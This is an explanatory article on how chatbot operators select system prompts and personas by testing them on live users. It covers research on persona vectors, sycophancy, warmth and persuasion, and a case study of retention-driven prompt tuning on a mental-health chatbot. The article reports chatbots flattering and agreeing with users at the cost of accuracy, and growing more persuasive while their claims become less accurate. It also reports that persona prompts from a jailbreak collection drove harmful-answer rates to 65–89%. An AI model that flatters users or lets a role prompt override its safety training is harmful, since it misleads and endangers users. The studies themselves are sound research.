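# How system prompts and personas are tuned on live chatbot users

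## System prompts, personas and the selection loop

A system prompt is text that the company running a chatbot (its operator) places before every conversation to instruct the underlying model. Users normally do not see it. The operator can rewrite it at any time, and the chatbot's tone, habits and some of its policies may change from the next conversation on, although the model stays the same. Operators edit their prompts for many reasons, such as fixing a fault, mentioning a new product or making replies warmer or shorter. Some also try several versions on their users, measure how the users react and keep the version that does best. Doing this repeatedly is an optimization process, and it can produce behaviour that nobody at the company intended.

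### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, which do not change while people chat with it. Everything else that shapes a reply is either input to the model, mostly text, or affects how the software picks words from the model's probabilities.

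The system prompt comes first in that input. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that Claude's web interface and apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage behaviours such as discussing topics factually. A system prompt may contain persona text, which describes the character, tone and manner the chatbot should present. A preset is a ready-made persona that the user picks from a menu. ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" preset was itself a system prompt and included the line "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human", according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

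Users add text of their own. ChatGPT lets them write custom instructions, and it saves memories, which are notes from earlier conversations that the software can supply in later ones. It also has finer style controls, such as brevity, formatting and the amount of emoji, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes as working alongside the chosen personality. These layers can interfere with one another. OpenAI warns on its help page for presets that a saved memory that the user prefers serious answers can tone down a playful preset. The conversation so far and the user's new message come after all these layers.

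Sampling settings are the only part that is not text. The best known, temperature, controls how often the software picks a less likely next word instead of the most likely one, so the same input can produce different replies.

Since the texts can conflict, the model needs a way to rank them. OpenAI (2024) specified that the application, not the model, labels each message with a role, such as developer or user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about the company's public document on intended model behaviour, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. Tone and style are near the bottom of this order, as defaults that a developer or user can override.

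Training can also build a persona into a model's weights. Besides writing the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI rewarded the model in training for the Nerdy style, and one verbal habit that came with the style spread to replies given without the prompt. Removing a persona's prompt therefore doesn't always remove the persona's traits from the model's replies.

A hypothetical company runs a writing coach called Juno on this system prompt: "You are Juno, a writing coach. Give honest advice in plain language." A user writes that she finished her first short story last night and wonders whether to send it to a magazine tomorrow. Juno advises her to wait a week, reread the story cold and show it to one friend first. The company then adds a sentence to the prompt: "End each reply with a question about the user's work." Given the same message, Juno offers the same advice, then asks, "What is the story about?"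 The question doesn't improve the advice, but it gives the user a reason to keep writing to Juno after she has her answer.

### Retraining and rewriting

The company could instead train the question-asking habit into the weights. OpenAI describes training GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own responses, which are rated using reward signals, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates it for launch. It released five major GPT-4o updates of this sort in about a year.

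Rewriting the prompt is much cheaper than fine-tuning, though the published figures come from different kinds of jobs. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that fine-tuning needs high-end processors and a good deal of labelled data and can take "hours or even days", whereas a changed prompt gives results almost at once. That is the time for a modest fine-tuning job, and a major update to a flagship chatbot combines many adjustments and takes more work. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports the price of rewriting in a study where a language model repeatedly revised a forecasting system's prompt. Each accepted revision cost about $2 in model calls, and a whole campaign with its final evaluation cost $50 to $100. The improved prompt was some 1,000 tokens (word fragments) longer, and the operator pays for that length on every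 call.

In *Embedding by Elicitation*, a study from Meta, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) write that proposing prompts typically takes far fewer resources than evaluating them, which often requires large online experiments across many users. A chatbot company with millions of users can run those experiments for very little money. A small company may be able to produce as many rewrites as it wants but have too few users to find out which works better.

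Operators can also release and undo prompt edits quickly. When ChatGPT became sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy), OpenAI's first fix was to change the system message. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI employee announcing that this fix had gone out "last night". An operator can remove one sentence from a prompt and leave the rest in place. It can also reverse a retrained model by restoring the old weights, but then it loses every other adjustment in the same update.

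The most important difference for oversight may be who can make the change. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning requires access to the weights and substantial computing power. Editing a prompt requires only permission to change a piece of text, which a product manager can have, as can a firm that rents someone else's model and has never seen the weights. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for such firms, calls personality an "operational lever" and supplies sample texts to adapt. A firm may require several people to approve a prompt edit, but the technique itself doesn't require this, whereas a training run can hardly happen without a team knowing about it.

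Prompt editing can still be effective. In *GEPA* (2025), automatic prompt revision beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Those results measure task performance, so they are only weak evidence about tone or persona.

### Measuring how users react

To learn what the added question does, Juno's company can run an A/B test. Software randomly assigns users to versions of the product, called arms, and the company compares the outcomes. One arm gets the incumbent (the prompt now in use) and the other gets the prompt with the extra sentence. Because the assignment is random, a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from the extra sentence.

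Retention and engagement are both very common outcome measures. Retention is whether people come back, and engagement is how much they use the product while they are there, for instance in minutes or messages. Retention can rise without engagement rising, as it did in a live experiment reported in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). The experiment compared a newly trained model with the one in production for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each arm. D1 retention, the share of users who returned the next day, rose by 2.15 percentage points. D7 retention, defined in that study as the share who returned at any point within seven days, rose by 2.60 points. Active minutes per user did not change, and sessions became 19% shorter, so a company that judged the two models by session length would presumably have rejected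 the new one.

The reported D1 gain in the same experiment was 2.52 times its standard error, which puts the standard error at about 0.85 points. Even with more than 13,000 users in the test, a true gain of one point would have been hard to tell from chance. A single sentence in a prompt may well have an effect of that size or smaller.

Retention and engagement are easily measured proxies for outcomes that operators care about but cannot easily measure. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tuned the prompt of a mental-health chatbot called Ash on D1 retention, which they concede is a "convenient proxy". They ultimately care about outcomes such as a change in symptoms, which are hard to measure and take too long to show up. Nearly anyone who tunes a chatbot on live users faces the same trade-off, because they can adjust a prompt using a metric that arrives in two days but mostly cannot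 use one that takes six months.

### The selection loop

The selection loop is a cycle of five steps:

1. Variation: a person or a language model writes one or more alternatives to the incumbent prompt.
2. Exposure: the operator puts the alternatives in front of users, ideally at random and alongside the incumbent.
3. Measurement: the operator records how the users in each arm react.
4. Promotion: the alternative with the best result becomes the new incumbent, provided that it beat the old one.
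5. Repetition: the next round of variation starts from the winner.

Zhu and colleagues write the promotion step as a formula. With $p_k$ for the incumbent in round $k$, $C_k$ for the set of new candidates and $\hat{R}(p)$ for the measured score of prompt $p$ (the notation is slightly simplified here),

$$p_{k+1} = \underset{p \,\in\, \{p_k\} \cup C_k}{\arg\max}\ \hat{R}(p).$$

The next prompt is whichever scored highest among the old prompt and the new candidates. Because the old prompt is included, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the prompt "never regresses". This is true of the measured score, but the hat on $R$ marks an estimate from a limited sample, so a new prompt can score highest by luck and still be worse than the one it replaced.

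Tuning a system prompt on live users means searching for the text that maximizes a score. Lin and colleagues treat system prompt tuning as black-box optimization, in which the optimizer submits a prompt and gets back one number, with no information about what produced it. In many deployments only one number is available, because measures like retention or user satisfaction describe a population and do not break down into a score for each reply.

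A system prompt can become good at bringing users back without anyone planning it. Suppose that five people at Juno's company each propose a sentence for the prompt. One wants more humour, another wants shorter answers, and a third suggests a closing question because she is curious about people's stories. The company tests all five on D1 retention, and the closing question wins. The next month, someone proposes that Juno mention what the user said she would do tomorrow, and that wins too. After a year, the prompt may be full of devices that bring people back, although nobody wrote them for that purpose and the model's weights never changed, because the company kept the sentences that did best on retention. Breeders got tamer animals in much the same way, by keeping the tame ones, long before anyone understood heredity. Prompt researchers now use evolutionary terms themselves. *Evolutionary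 System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes mutation, crossover and "direct evolutionary competition" among system prompts, combined with training of the weights.

The forecasting study suggests two limits of such a loop. Essentially all the gains that held up on data outside the loop came from the first revision, and the 8 to 13 later revisions in each campaign at best matched it, so repeating the loop does not guarantee further improvement. Also, when forecast error was the only score, the search settled on prompts that restricted the use of news text, and the system's ability to catch the direction of a movement collapsed. The score did not measure that ability, so the search did not select for it. Forecasting is very different from conversation, but this second problem can arise whenever a score omits something of value, and retention omits a great deal.

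### When a prompt change belongs to a loop

Many prompt changes have nothing to do with selection on users. Three conditions separate those that do:

- There were alternatives. At least two texts could have ended up in use (the old prompt may be one of them).
- The operator observed how users reacted, whether through return visits, ratings or complaints.
- The decision depended on those reactions. Had they come out the other way, the operator would have kept a different text.

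If Juno's company updates a price in the prompt, it doesn't look at users' reactions, so the change fails the user condition. If it runs a proper A/B test but the founder has already promised the question feature to investors and will ship it regardless, the test has no effect on the decision. If it drops the closing question after a week of irritated emails, all three conditions hold, but only for one round of selection. The company has a loop once it does this regularly and builds each change on the last. Much of the research on automatic prompt optimization also fails the user condition. Lin and colleagues motivate their method with retention and satisfaction, but their experiments score prompts by accuracy on fixed benchmark questions.

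Outsiders can rarely check whether an operator's decision depended on users' reactions, because they would need to know what the operator would have done if the reactions had been different. Published prompts help only a little. Anthropic says that it periodically updates Claude's system prompt "to improve Claude's responses", and for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, while other chats use unpublished versions. A reader who compares two dated versions can see that the text changed, but not whether anyone measured users' reactions in between or based any decision on the measurements.

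### Who or what selects

Something has to pick the winner, and it makes a difference whether that is a metric, the users themselves or the company's managers.

An operator can choose between versions by a fixed rule based on a metric, as happened with D1 retention on Ash. The metric can detect differences too small for any person to notice, but it measures nothing outside its definition. OpenAI's Model Spec commits the company to the aim of optimizing responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". An operator could sincerely hold that aim and still drift towards optimizing for time-on-site, if the metric it uses to choose versions happens to rise with time-on-site. Detecting this requires examining the metric and what moves with it.

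Users can choose a persona themselves by selecting a preset. ChatGPT's help page lists Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, and shows the same questions answered in each style. In one example, a user asks whether she is overthinking an hour without a reply to her message. In the Efficient style, ChatGPT replies that she is assuming intent from silence, while in the Friendly style it reassures her that life might have got busy. OpenAI states that the choice doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. Choosing a preset is deliberate, unlike a return visit, and affects only the user who chooses it. It feeds a selection loop only if the operator acts on how many users choose each preset, for example by retiring unpopular presets or moving the default towards the popular ones.

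Managers choose prompt changes when they respond to complaints or follow their own views. While testing GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, OpenAI employees noticed that the model used goblin metaphors oddly often. The company had begun training the model before it found the cause, so it added a line to the prompt to suppress them. Staff made this change on their own judgement, without testing variants on users. Complaints from the public are harder to classify. They are user reactions, but they come only from people annoyed enough to write, and a manager decides which ones count.

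Selectors can also be combined. On Ash, clinicians reviewed every candidate prompt before it reached any user, and automated checks for safety violations and sycophancy could block a candidate's promotion regardless of its retention. Retention was used only to choose among the prompts that passed.

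## How far a change of instructions moves a chatbot's behaviour

A selection loop can only choose among the behaviours that different prompts produce, so its effect depends on how much changing the prompt changes the replies. In experiments that vary little besides the prompt, the replies often change a great deal, but the people who read them usually change much less.

### Why a few sentences affect every reply

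A model writes a reply one token at a time, and each new token joins the input from which the model computes the probabilities for the next. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability of a whole reply $y$ is then

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

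The system prompt $s$ appears in every factor on the right, so editing it can change the odds of every token in every reply to every user without changing $\theta$. Most of those odds may hardly change. When Juno's company adds its sentence about closing questions, the advice to wait a week stays about as likely as before. The main change comes just after the advice, where a question becomes much more likely than the end of the reply.

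The formula leaves open how big the change will be, because that depends on what the model learned in training about texts that begin like $s$. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers one account. It treats the input as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the sort of character who is speaking. For two concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, Bayes' rule gives

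$$\frac{p(c_1 \mid s)}{p(c_2 \mid s)} = \frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)} \times \frac{p(s \mid c_1)}{p(s \mid c_2)}.$$

*Belief Dynamics* reports that, for personas in five domains, the probability of the persona rises along an S-shaped curve as researchers add examples to the input. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds start at 81 to 1 against a sarcastic character, and each sarcastic line in the input triples the odds in its favour. Two lines raise the probability of sarcasm from about 1% to 10%, two more raise it to 50%, and another two to 90%. An operator's prompt consists mostly of instructions, not examples, so the result carries over only loosely, but it suggests why one extra sentence may have little effect and the next a large one.

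### Personas as directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a prompt's effect in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, did this with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a method that Chen and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. For each trait, they had another model write five pairs of opposed system prompts. For empathy, one prompt of a pair called for compassion and the other for detachment. They ran every prompt on 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job, and a third model rated how strongly each of the 400 replies showed the trait. They dropped the replies that did not match their prompt, averaged the activations on each side and subtracted. The result is a persona vector,

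$$v_\ell = \bar{a}_\ell(Y^+) - \bar{a}_\ell(Y^-),$$

where $\bar{a}_\ell$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ of the model, $Y^+$ is the set of replies that show the trait and $Y^-$ the set that show its opposite.

Researchers can use such a vector to score a new system prompt before the chatbot replies, by measuring how far the activations at the prompt's last token point along it. Karny and colleagues checked the scores on prompts written to express a trait at a level from 1 to 5. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. They compared the scores only with the wording of the prompts, not with how the chatbot then behaved in conversation. They also chose the layer where the fit was best, which probably makes the figures too high.

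Researchers test whether a persona vector controls behaviour by adding it to the model's activations as it writes, $\tilde{a}_\ell = a_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is called steering. In an example from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), adding an "arbiter" vector partway through a model's reasoning made it commit to a solution and stop. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies steering to strategic games, where behaviour can be counted, for example as the number of dollars the model shares.

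In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and collected 1,200 replies for each. The main dimension of variation in the models' activations ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant persona close to the latter. The roles lined up similarly along this dimension in all three models (pairwise correlations were above 0.92). The same dimensions were already present in the public version of Gemma from before assistant training. A persona prompt therefore seems to move the model around in a space of characters that it has already learned from its training text.

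### Prompts that make a chatbot agree

The cleanest prompt-only experiment on sycophancy is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The chatbots differed only in their system prompts, one of which also encouraged the chatbot to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The underlying model was randomly chosen to be GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

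The baseline chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. The extra instruction roughly doubled that gap, to 59 points. The way participants steered the chats cannot explain the difference, because the gap also grew, from 23 points to 66, in the chatbots' first replies to standard opening messages. The baseline's slant was about average compared with the 54 other models Conlon and Schwardmann measured, but with the instruction it was well beyond theirs.

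The participants' decisions moved much less. People with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the baseline chatbot than if they decided alone, presumably because the slanted advice still contained useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The extra instruction weakened this effect, but the chat still did not detectably polarize people compared with no chat.

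Those were short chats about mostly impersonal choices. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations about personal dilemmas, in one study over three weeks. It used the same GPT-4o model throughout and compared a version instructed to affirm the user's views with a neutral one. Among 391 people who had one conversation, those with the affirming version rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher and its esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths) 0.73 higher, but did not find it significantly more informative. In another study, of 592 people, one affirming conversation made participants expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations).

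The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 participants, some of whom used no chatbot. Users of the affirming version ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small for one person, but it came from a change of style in a dozen conversations.

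Results of this kind depend heavily on the chatbot used for comparison. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with disagreeable ones did the reverse. When two chatbots push in opposite directions, the gap between them is wider than the gap between either one and an ordinary chatbot. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in those experiments had no effect on attitudes. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes another set of experiments, with more than 2,400 participants, that compared a sycophantic model with one the researchers had told to be critical but polite.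 Such comparisons show how much an operator's choice between two styles matters, but not how a sycophantic chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have used none.

### Warmth and persuasion, by prompt and by training

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made models warmer both through instructions and through fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, they rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on them. On factual and medical questions, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message contained a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"). Two of the models were also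 fine-tuned to be cold, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the cause seems to be warmth rather than fine-tuning itself.

The same researchers then put the warmth instructions into a system prompt for two of the models, without changing their weights. Errors rose again, but the increase was smaller and less consistent across tasks. When the message contained a false belief, errors rose by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. These are maximums, so they don't show that prompting raised errors as much as fine-tuning did on average. Still, a prompt that asks only for a kinder tone can make a chatbot less accurate, and an operator who measures only how much users like the tone won't notice.

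There is much more data on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A basic prompt ("Be as persuasive as you can") moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt that called for facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, 27% more. Prompts based on two established persuasion techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

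Training had effects of about the same order. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although OpenAI presumably did not intend the update to make the model more politically persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to increase persuasion deliberately. Fine-tuning open models on the most persuasive earlier dialogues had almost no effect. In a second method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a separate scoring model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This added 2.3 points on open models but only about 0.6 on commercial ones. The best prompt therefore gained roughly as much as the best purpose-built method, while requiring almost no extra resources.

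Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that selected prompts on persuasion alone would therefore have picked the less accurate chatbot.

### Automatic search compared with reinforcement learning

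The experiments above compare prompts that people wrote. *GEPA*, the study in which automatic prompt revision beat reinforcement learning on average, tests how much further a search for better prompts can move a model's behaviour. In each round, the method runs a prompt on a few tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and proposes a revised prompt. The revision joins the pool of candidate prompts if it scores better than the original on those tasks. The final scores with the open model Qwen3 8B were as follows.

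| Task | What it tests | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | *GEPA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Delegating a request without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
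| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs per task, while the prompt search used between 1,839 and 7,051. On a commercial model, GPT-4.1 Mini, the search raised the average score from 53 to 65. Prompts found for the smaller Qwen model also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so a good prompt for one model can sometimes improve another.

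The gains vary widely, and the starting prompts help explain why. For one step of HotpotQA, the original prompt was one line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The prompt search expanded this into a page of advice, which included telling the model to look for whatever the first search had missed. Much of the improvement may have come from telling the model what its task was. Training the weights worked better than changing the prompt on competition mathematics, where a better description of the task helps less.

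The results also depended on how the search chose which prompt to revise next. The simple selection loop, which always revises the current best prompt, improved the average score on four tasks by 6 points. Choosing from all the prompts that were best on at least one example improved it by 12 points. When the search revised only the best prompt, it tended to stop improving after one good idea.

Every task in *GEPA* had an answer that a program could score, and the search could often read why an attempt had failed. In open conversation, a user who doesn't come back leaves no explanation, and there may be no right answer, for instance when someone asks whether to end a friendship. *GEPA* is evidence that rewording a prompt can improve performance a lot on well-defined tasks, but it doesn't test whether a search on live users can find comparable gains.

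### Where instructions lose their hold

Small changes of wording can have effects that are hard to predict. In another experiment, *GEPA* ran the search in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt still described the task correctly but also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving an answer. This is close to a worst case, because the search was designed to find failures. But people also misjudge ordinary prompts. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write a prompt for a supportive companion and predict its traits. For 11 of 15 traits, the predictions differed systematically from the persona scores (which are themselves only predictions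 of behaviour). The scores also changed with the length of a prompt even when its meaning stayed the same.

The conditional formula gives a reason to expect instructions to fade in long conversations, because $x$ keeps growing while $s$ stays the same length. Direct evidence is more limited. Lu and colleagues had frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbot stayed near its default persona in coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The latest user message predicted well how close the chatbot was to that persona, so the subject seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. These chatbots had no system prompt, so the study measured drift from the trained persona, not from an operator's instruction. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users had conversations of 7 to 20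 turns and rated the affirming version as more understanding throughout. This suggests that a simple style instruction lasts at least that long, though each conversation started afresh with the prompt in place.

Instructions can also conflict with a model's training, and either can prevail. When Lu and colleagues gave models a role close to the default assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically did the job but still identified themselves as an AI. A model told to be a debugger and asked for its name answered "My name is Qwen". It introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, only after the researchers steered its activations away from the assistant persona. Prompts overrode trained refusals much more easily. Asked harmful questions with no special prompt, the three models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With system prompts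 that assigned them a persona likely to comply, the rate was between 65% and 89%. Those prompts came from a collection built to defeat safety training, and the models are mid-sized open ones, so a current flagship model may well resist better.

A chatbot will still flatter users to some extent if the operator's prompt doesn't mention flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found that leaving out any instruction to agree was not enough to make a chatbot neutral, so they used a second model call to remove the remaining affirming language from each reply. A well-written prompt might also have worked, and they did get a challenging chatbot by inserting an invented earlier exchange in which the user asks for criticism.

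### Which behaviours move easily

A prompt seems to work best when it asks for more of a behaviour the model can already produce, such as agreeing, showing warmth, including facts in an argument or favouring one side's points. Political slant may also belong here, judging by the New York Times test of Grok's political answers. Prompts do less for skills the model lacks, such as solving harder mathematics problems, and a mild role prompt doesn't stop the model from identifying as an AI.

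It is probably also easier to strengthen a model's existing slant than to reduce it. A single instruction doubled a slant that training had already given the model, while getting a neutral tone took additional methods. If this holds more generally, a team that writes prompt variants without thinking about sycophancy will more easily increase it than reduce it, and the selection loop will have many flattering variants to choose from.

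## Searching for better system prompts by testing them on live users

Slingshot AI, a mental-health company, has repeatedly tested software-written system prompts on users of its chatbot Ash and selected among them based on how often users returned. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, published the method and the results of eight rounds. They estimate that the process raised D1 retention by about 13%. Their paper seems to be the most detailed public account of tuning a system prompt on live users, and it includes enough statistics for outsiders to redo much of the arithmetic.

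### One cycle on Ash

Ash's system prompt contains its conversational strategies and safety protocols. Each cycle starts with thousands of conversations that users have had under the current prompt. A group of language-model agents that can run code analyzes them. One agent looks for patterns of failure and lists hypotheses about flaws in the prompt, and a second picks the most promising ones. Other agents each take one hypothesis, count how often the pattern occurs and read examples. The remaining agents use the findings to write complete new prompts.

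Since these conversations have no answer key, the agents describe behaviours they notice in the transcripts and measure how common each one is and how closely it correlates with users coming back. Retention is therefore used twice, first to guide the writing of candidate prompts and later to choose between them. The staff of the imaginary Juno proposed sentences for reasons of their own, whereas Ash's candidates are aimed at retention even before testing.

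One run of the agents costs $66.07 on average (between $53.42 and $132.73) and takes a little over an hour. Eight runs cost roughly $530.

Clinical experts then review the candidates. One to three went forward in each cycle, depending on how many the experts passed, and in eight cycles the experts never edited a prompt by hand. The selected prompts then go into an A/B test that lasts about 48 hours. Each user stays in one arm until the cycle ends, and the software reshuffles everyone for the next. The software can also end a test early and restore the old prompt if Ash starts handling crises worse.

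To choose a winner, the company first removes any candidate that does worse on its safety or sycophancy checks. Write $\mu_p$ for the share of users on prompt $p$ who came back the next day, and $p_k$ for the incumbent. The score of a candidate is its relative change in retention,

$$\delta(p) = 100 \times \frac{\mu_p - \mu_{p_k}}{\mu_{p_k}},$$

so a rise from 30% to 31.5% counts as +5%. The promotion rule given earlier then applies to the candidates that passed the checks: the one with the largest $\delta(p)$ becomes the new incumbent if its gain is above zero, and otherwise the old prompt stays.

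This is a form of hill climbing, a search that accepts only changes that improve the result. It can find better prompts without knowing in advance what a good one looks like, but it may miss the best one. Every candidate in Ash's search descends from a single incumbent prompt, whereas *GEPA* did better on benchmarks when it kept several parents.

The rule sets no minimum for the size of a gain or the evidence behind it, so a candidate that is slightly ahead after two days becomes the prompt for all users.

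### The eight cycles

Seven of the eight cycles produced a new prompt. In the table, the adjusted gain is the company's estimate after a correction for luck.

| Cycle | Promoted change | Measured gain in D1 retention | Standard error | Chance that it beats the old prompt | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial SAGE prompt | +5.91% | 5.00% | 88% | +1.63% |
| 2 | First-session depth pacing | +2.45% | 2.74% | 82% | +1.48% |
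| 3 | None (incumbent kept) | – | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Depth pacing and jargon ban | +1.52% | 4.46% | 63% | +1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | +5.12% | 2.43% | 98% | +2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.77% | 2.42% | 77% | +1.30% |
| 7 | Vary moves across turns | +3.09% | 2.16% | 92% | +1.91% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | +6.53% | 3.07% | 98% | +2.53% |

The chance that the new prompt is better than the old one comes from dividing the gain by its standard error and looking up the result on a bell curve. For cycle 8, 6.53 divided by 3.07 is 2.13, which corresponds to a 98% chance. Only cycles 5 and 8 passed the usual 95% mark. In cycle 4, the company changed the prompt for all its users when the chance that the new one was better was only slightly above 50%.

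That can be a sensible policy if retention is all that matters, since the candidate that looks best is still the best guess. But a new prompt also changes how the chatbot talks to people in ways nobody is measuring, and those changes remain even if the gain in retention isn't real.

Seven winners in eight cycles is also less impressive than it sounds. If every candidate had been exactly as good as the incumbent, the incumbent would have come first only one time in four in a cycle with three candidates. The company tested 19 candidates in all, and chance alone would still have produced a "winner" in five or six of the eight cycles.

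### Correcting for luck

Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives the naive total:

$$1.0591 \times 1.0245 \times 1.0152 \times 1.0512 \times 1.0177 \times 1.0309 \times 1.0653 = 1.294,$$

or +29.4%. Zhu and colleagues reject this figure because of the winner's curse. The measured gain of any candidate is its true effect plus noise, and the candidate with the highest measurement is likely to be one whose noise was favourable. Three worthless candidates tested with a standard error of 3% would, on average, have a "best" one that appeared to raise retention by about 1.8%. Whoever picks the winner and then quotes its measured gain has counted the good luck as an effect, and in a chain of cycles this happens every time.

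Their remedy is to shrink each gain towards what a typical candidate achieves. They assume that the true effects of all 19 candidates, including the losers, come from one bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. They estimate from the data that $\mu$ is +1.02% and $\tau$ is 1.88%. The measurements had an average standard error of 3.05%, so the noise in the tests was larger than the real differences between the prompts.

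If a candidate's measured gain is $y$ and its standard error is $s$, the best estimate of its true effect is

$$\hat\theta = \mu + b\,(y - \mu), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

The factor $b$ is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a precise measurement, which keeps nearly all of its distance from the average, and close to 0 for a noisy one. For cycle 8,

$$b = \frac{1.88^2}{1.88^2 + 3.07^2} = \frac{3.53}{3.53 + 9.42} = 0.27,$$

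$$\hat\theta = 1.02 + 0.27 \times (6.53 - 1.02) \approx 2.5.$$

The largest gain of the series, +6.53%, thus shrinks to about +2.5%. Cycle 1's measured gain was almost as large, but its test was much noisier ($b = 0.12$), so the gain shrinks to +1.63%. Compounding the adjusted gains gives +13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

As a cross-check, Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection 200,000 times with made-up candidates drawn from the same bell curve, to estimate how much picking winners inflates their measured results. Subtracting that bias left a total of +11.1%. D1 retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but they don't treat this as confirmation, since the app and its users were changing for other reasons too.

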